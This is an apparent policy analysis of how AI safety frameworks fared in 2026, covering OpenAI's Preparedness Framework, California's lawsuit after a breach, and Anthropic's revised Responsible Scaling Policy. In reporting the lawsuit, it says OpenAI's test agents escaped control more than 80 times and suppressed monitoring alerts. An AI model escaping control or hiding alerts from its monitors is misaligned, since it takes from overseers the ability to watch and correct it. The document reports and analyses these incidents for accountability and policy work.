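In September OpenAI released Astra with a Critical rating. The framework allows the release of such a model if OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks, both during development and before deployment. OpenAI also judges whether the reduction is sufficient.

Still, the threshold had some effect. OpenAI told the public about an unreleased model's abilities, paused some of its work and tightened its security. It also kept the threshold nearly unchanged while applying it. The August announcement defines Critical in almost the same words as the April 2025 version of the framework. xAI, by contrast, had removed its two numerical limits only weeks before. In September OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach, and had not replaced it with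 the newer one. If OpenAI rewrites the promise to halt, SB 53 will require it to publish the change and its reasons, but not to keep any version of the promise.

### California sues under older laws

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the breach. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, which is something that harms or endangers a community. The complaint's opening pages don't mention SB 53 or any watchdog's complaint.

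The state uses OpenAI's public promises mainly as evidence that the company misled people. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, although it had omitted or removed safeguards during testing and missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also says that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A company can break the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public, whether or not another law requires it to keep its promises.

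SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for this lawsuit. The breach killed nobody, and nothing suggests it caused damage approaching $1 billion. Loss of control without death or injury usually isn't a reportable incident either, because legislators narrowed some categories to events that cause actual harm. Most importantly, SB 53 provides a penalty but doesn't let the Attorney General seek an order changing how a company tests its models.

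Bonta wants such an order. He has also asked the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of customers OpenAI misled.

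SB 53 could still come into the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices and plaintiffs can often use it to pursue a breach of another law. But the state did not present the lawsuit as a test of whether OpenAI followed its safety framework, and it could win without a ruling on either of the Midas Project's arguments about the text.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the breach, and to its stronger safeguards. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General. The state, however, says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

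The lawsuit may lead companies to publish less, because part of the state's case comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. But if OpenAI withheld the details of most of the 80 incidents, as the state alleges, the public got an incomplete picture from its reports, and the state had little choice but to use its legal powers. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

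Four advocacy groups sued four days before the state did. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The groups couldn't enforce SB 53 themselves, but private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. Groups whose main concern is a future catastrophe may find it difficult to show such a loss.

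The groups cite the July breach and other incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, and argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent the dangers they themselves describe. Their demand is much broader than the Midas Project's. A court could fairly easily order OpenAI to publish a risk level, but it would have far more trouble deciding how, or whether, five companies may go on developing AI.

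### What the campaigners changed

| Event in 2026 | Most likely cause | Evidence that campaigners contributed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February: OpenAI admits its cyber rule is ambiguous | The Midas Project's complaint | Strong |
| May: OpenAI publishes a second framework | New legal duties | None beyond the timing |
| August: OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | Its own tests, soon after the breach | None |
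| September: OpenAI still publishes no level for loss of control | OpenAI's choice of framework | The complaint produced only a denial |
| November: California sues | The breach | Weak |

The dates are the best evidence of what prompted the lawsuit. More than five months passed between the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's disclosure of the breach on 21 July, and the Attorney General took no public action in that time. He opened an investigation within about two months of the breach. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that he announced the investigation and served a subpoena in September. IBTimes UK dates the subpoena to October. Both dates may be right, since the complaint filed in the lawsuit refers to more than one subpoena.

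Other states reacted to the breach too. In August a coalition of attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to an announcement by the Iowa Attorney General. The advocacy groups' lawsuit can't have prompted California's lawsuit, because the state's investigation was already well under way when the groups sued.

The Attorney General's office would not comment on the February complaint, so he may have been investigating it privately. Watchdogs may also have made his staff more familiar with OpenAI's promises before the breach. But his own complaint describes the breach and similar incidents, and does not visibly draw on the Midas Project's dispute over the table.

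The February complaint identified a real weakness in OpenAI's protection against models that act against their developer's intentions. Five months later, OpenAI's agents acted that way. Accepting the complaint might not have prevented the breach, because the disputed rule covered large-scale internal use of one model, while the breach came from tests of other, experimental models for which OpenAI had deliberately removed some safeguards. But OpenAI might have examined its monitoring sooner if it had treated the complaint as a safety warning and not only as an argument about wording.

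The monitoring that OpenAI introduced for Astra in August was close to what the Midas Project had wanted in February. OpenAI attributed the new measures to its test results. The breach had also just shown how badly its existing monitoring could fail, and the company called the attack a "warning shot". Legal risk may have influenced the decision too, because by then OpenAI had a duty to follow its framework. However, OpenAI mentioned neither SB 53 nor its critics in the announcement.

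OpenAI also responded to the breach by asking for more regulation. In August it proposed expanded safety requirements for California, a year after urging the state not to duplicate European rules. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that the extra staff, technology and review committees would cost smaller developers more and create a "moat" around established companies. The concern is reasonable, but SB 53's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and legislators could keep a similar threshold for new requirements.

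## Anthropic: a strong promise withdrawn

OpenAI retained its promise to halt development but decided for itself what the promise required. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had made a broader promise of the same kind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 and published its reasons.

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023 and was the first safety framework of its kind. Gallagher calls the promise the strongest safety commitment any leading AI company had made. The policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels and the safeguards Anthropic would need at each. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.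 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, describes the promise as covering deployment as well as development.

### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic loosened the policy several times before it withdrew the central promise. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also allowed six months between full assessments instead of three, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. These changes gave Anthropic more discretion, but the reasons for them were sensible. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

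Two changes in 2025 are harder to defend. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with third-level safeguards, without having published the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated". Anthropic had dropped the promise in an earlier revision, but Obsolete found that the main version history did not mention this and that readers had to open a marked-up PDF to see it.

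Shortly before the same release, Anthropic also narrowed its third-level security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. It reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from a few employees. That may be right, but it eased the standard days before a model first had to meet it.

### What version 3.0 replaced

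Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic puts the safeguards it believes would keep catastrophic risk low in its recommendations for the industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

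| | 2023 to 2025 | Since February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic must delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors |
| Safeguards for future models | Required at each safety level | A "strong argument" that the risk is low, recommended for all developers |
| Plans for improving safety | Mostly part of the requirements | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and can change |
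| Regular reports | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk reports every three to six months, covering some internal models |

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, as news reports said, but two narrower promises remain. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic promises to delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

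Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for changing the policy. In that case Anthropic has promised only to "strongly consider" a pause. If it proceeds mainly because others are creating the same risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must both approve the risk report.

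Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Some of the changes strengthened outside scrutiny. For example, the Trust can now demand an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. The July text of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, also requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from a public report. But the company now has to show the complete report to at least 200 employees instead of to all staff with ordinary clearance.

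The definition of a highly capable model matters more, because both remaining promises to delay depend on it. Under the February version, a model met the definition if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Under the July version, a model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research has probably doubled the overall rate of progress. Anthropic would not consider the second condition met if AI made research much faster than it would otherwise be but progress from other sources slowed by the same amount.

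Anthropic explained this openly and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Looking at the overall rate makes some sense, because the company wants to detect runaway acceleration. But AI could be doing much of Anthropic's research before either promise applied. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Claude accounted for more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, although writing code is only part of a researcher's job.

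### Competitors, and pressure on the tests

Anthropic presents the change as the answer to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Fortune (2026) also quotes him as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

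This argument is strongest against a long pause. The original promise was to pause temporarily, and Anthropic would probably have kept its place among the leading developers if it had delayed several weeks to finish a safeguard. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, but by its own account, its hope that others would follow had changed since then. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the company's assessment that parts of its plan had "played out as we hoped, but others have not". Other developers had written frameworks and some governments had passed laws based on them, but there was still no agreement on how dangerous the models were.

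Every other company could make the same argument. If each developer waits for the rest, none of them pauses, and the most dangerous moment is likely to come when several companies are close together. Anthropic accepts that it cannot solve this alone and writes that third parties should judge the safety of all the leading developers. It also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before keeping it had caused the problem it predicted.

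Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision inside Anthropic, gave a different reason. According to Gallagher, he had helped design the original policy, although he did not work at Anthropic then. He said the original policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding a dangerous capability could force a very expensive slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

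Karnofsky was describing a general weakness of strict rules. World Bank staff had a similar incentive when they put the Qinghai settlement in Category B, as did Asian Development Bank staff when they classed new expressways as rehabilitation. In the Chinese pollution experiment, however, plants could not reinterpret their own readings, because outsiders controlled the sensors and the limits. If pressure was distorting Anthropic's tests, or was likely to, the company could likewise have kept the pause and let someone else decide when a model had reached the threshold.

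In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that policies like this one "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Gallagher explains that they expected the investors and computing companies that pay for AI training to reject safety commitments that reduced their returns, which would force even a company founded on safety to behave like any other.

The prediction was largely right about the pause. It was less accurate about the rest of the policy, since Anthropic put its third-level safeguards in place and has kept them. Anthropic also stood by its inconvenient limits on military use of Claude, which ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal activities. On the day it released version 3.0 of the policy, the US defence secretary gave it until the end of the week to relax those limits. In November the company was still in a legal battle with the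 White House over such restrictions, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). A self-written rule can therefore survive strong pressure, at least when following it means losing some customers rather than falling behind other AI developers.

### A separate document for the law

When SB 53 made safety frameworks binding in January 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still contained the general promise to pause. But to comply with the law, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before it took effect, rather than use that policy.

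Gallagher describes the compliance document as "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy. She says it defines tiers of risk but does not bind Anthropic to particular safeguards at each tier. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because the company designed it to be easy to pass. Her organisation, the Midas Project, campaigns against weak frameworks, so this is a critic's reading. SB 53 sets a minimum for what a framework must cover, but not for how strong the safeguards must be.

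The voluntary policy adds the regular risk reports and the goals for improving safety. It also lets staff report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside firm is supposed to check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. If only the compliance framework is binding, California cannot penalise Anthropic for breaking promises that appear only in the voluntary policy.

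Anthropic says it keeps separate documents so that the voluntary policy can stay focused on the worst dangers. In that policy, it uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, not as SB 53 defines the term. One reasonable argument for the separation is that if every sentence could lead to a penalty, lawyers would probably remove the ambitious goals and frank admissions, and the public would learn less. But legislators had let companies write their own frameworks partly so that the law would make their promises binding, and a company avoids that if it puts its strongest promises in another document.

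Anthropic may not have avoided it. SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough that the voluntary policy might count too, as with OpenAI's two frameworks, even if it is called voluntary.

Even if Anthropic had used one document, it could still have dropped the promise to pause in February by publishing the new text and a justification, and it did publish both. The separate document mattered more in the eight weeks before that, when breaking the promise might otherwise have led to a penalty, and it matters for whatever Anthropic promises next.

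### METR inside the company

Other changes gave outsiders more information. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, the AI evaluation group, had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared the METR staff to examiners who work inside a bank. It can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

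This goes well beyond the external review in the voluntary policy, in which reviewers receive a risk report and have 30 days to comment. That review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that the public can't judge it. People inside the company are also much more likely than outside watchdogs to find out whether it tested a model properly.

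The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, because examiners work for a regulator that can penalise a bank, while METR can only publish what it finds. Grant and Keohane would say that the arrangement improves judgement but adds no sanction. Anthropic can presumably also end it. There is no clear evidence that outside pressure led to the arrangement. Anthropic had promised in February to work towards external review, and it announced the access a month before the largest public campaign against the company.

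Anthropic has also met at least one of its new public goals. In February it gave itself until January 2027 to build a system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this in October, after comparing the system with bounties it ran between April and September. Anthropic graded the result itself. It had also chosen a goal it expected to reach, so the result doesn't show what the company would do if a goal conflicted with a release.

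### The statement before the stock-market listing

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They write that the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and has lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

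*AISN #86*, an issue of the centre's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that at least 80 people had signed at the launch and more than 1,000 had signed six days later. They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the founder of the Midas Project. *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the signers included both people who want AI built as fast as possible and people who want to slow it down. This range of views makes it harder to dismiss the criticism as the view of one faction, but also harder to tell what the signers want Anthropic to do. Some signers have interests of their own, such as Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the competing developer xAI.

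Some of the accusations are better supported than others. Anthropic's filing for the listing supports the one about self-improvement. According to Mint, the company told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, which may give it a competitive advantage. The centre's claim that Anthropic tried to weaken safety bills in California and New York needs more evidence, particularly since Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53. The word "quietly" fits how Anthropic dropped its promise to define the fourth safety level, but not the February revision, which the company announced in a blog post and defended in interviews.

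Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay proposing principles for AI legislation and listing steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. The essay sets out Anthropic's position but isn't clearly a reply to the signers.

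There is no sign so far that the statement changed Anthropic's conduct or the text of its policy. The listing went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, the largest sum on record. That is weak evidence about whether investors cared, because the press was already reporting the share price on the day the statement appeared. The signers had also chosen to address investors, who might see a claim that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI as a reason to buy.

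Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, states that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy before its stock market listing. The Financial Times attributed the new safety fears to advances in Anthropic's AI in its headline, so the campaign was probably not the reason for the activation.

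Unlike most of the complaints against development banks, the statement also proposes no specific remedy. The signers ask the public to reject the company's attempt to amass power, rather than asking Anthropic to restore the pause or make the voluntary policy binding. Anthropic could not show that it had complied with the signers' request.

### Changing a rule or breaking it

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promise. The admission gave governments and employees who had counted on a pause time to stop doing so before an emergency. It also let critics examine Anthropic's reasons before the situation the company feared had arisen, whereas xAI gave its reasons only when it released a model above its own limit on dishonesty. An open change also relieves staff of the pressure Karnofsky described,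 because a company that keeps a rule it doesn't intend to follow will sooner or later have to misread its tests or its own text.

But Mowshowitz also argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and had made later agreements between companies and governments harder. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of its promise to pause can't get those years back. Critics can also still cite a rule that an institution has broken but not withdrawn. The Inspection Panel could find against the World Bank over Qinghai because the resettlement policy was still in force, and complainants lost some of their ability to win such findings when the Bank redrafted its safeguards. SB 53 adds to the problem because a company can be penalized for breaking its framework but not for weakening it.

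Openness is better for people who need to know what a company will do, but worse for people trying to change what it does, unless changing the rule is slow or difficult. Anthropic can change its policy quickly and easily. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the company can publish it on the day it takes effect. In a second post, Mowshowitz therefore called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". A notice period would help. If a weaker rule took effect only six months after publication, Anthropic could still correct a mistake, but it could not drop a safeguard in time for the next release.

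### Does pressure discourage promises?

The organisers of the November statement wrote that Anthropic's competitors were in the same race, but they singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Anti-sweatshop campaigns similarly concentrated on prominent companies with good reputations. Anthropic could be criticised for withdrawing a promise to pause only because it had made one. IBM and Samsung, which have not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, have faced no comparable pressure. An executive at another developer might reasonably conclude that it is safer to promise little and keep the wording vague.

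However, the order of events doesn't support the idea that criticism drove Anthropic away from its promise. Anthropic dropped the pause nine months before the statement, citing competition and its own tests. Companies with weaker promises also face pressure. The Midas Project has pursued Google, xAI and especially OpenAI, and California sued OpenAI.

If the signers are right that Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts investors and staff, the company has already gained something from its promises and should have expected criticism for withdrawing one. Without such criticism, any company could gain the same reputation by promising a pause it never intended to make. Some discouragement from making promises is therefore useful, because it mostly deters those that a company doubts it can keep.

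Criticism does more harm when it treats a company that kept most of a strong promise no better than one that promised nothing. The November statement comes close to this, since it does not mention the safeguards Anthropic kept or METR's access. A campaign that compared all developers on the same measures would give each a reason to improve, as the Future of Life Institute's index tries to do. It would be hard to show statistically whether criticism of one large developer makes the others promise less, because there are so few of them. Internal documents about why a company weakened a particular promise would be better evidence.

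A common minimum standard would reduce the penalty for promising more than others, because a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by promising nothing. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. She wants an independent body to write the standards under a regulator's supervision, as with American accounting rules. Anthropic's policy also recommends that third parties decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether they have done so. Anthropic and Gallagher, one of its sharpest critics, largely agree on this point, but no such body exists yet.
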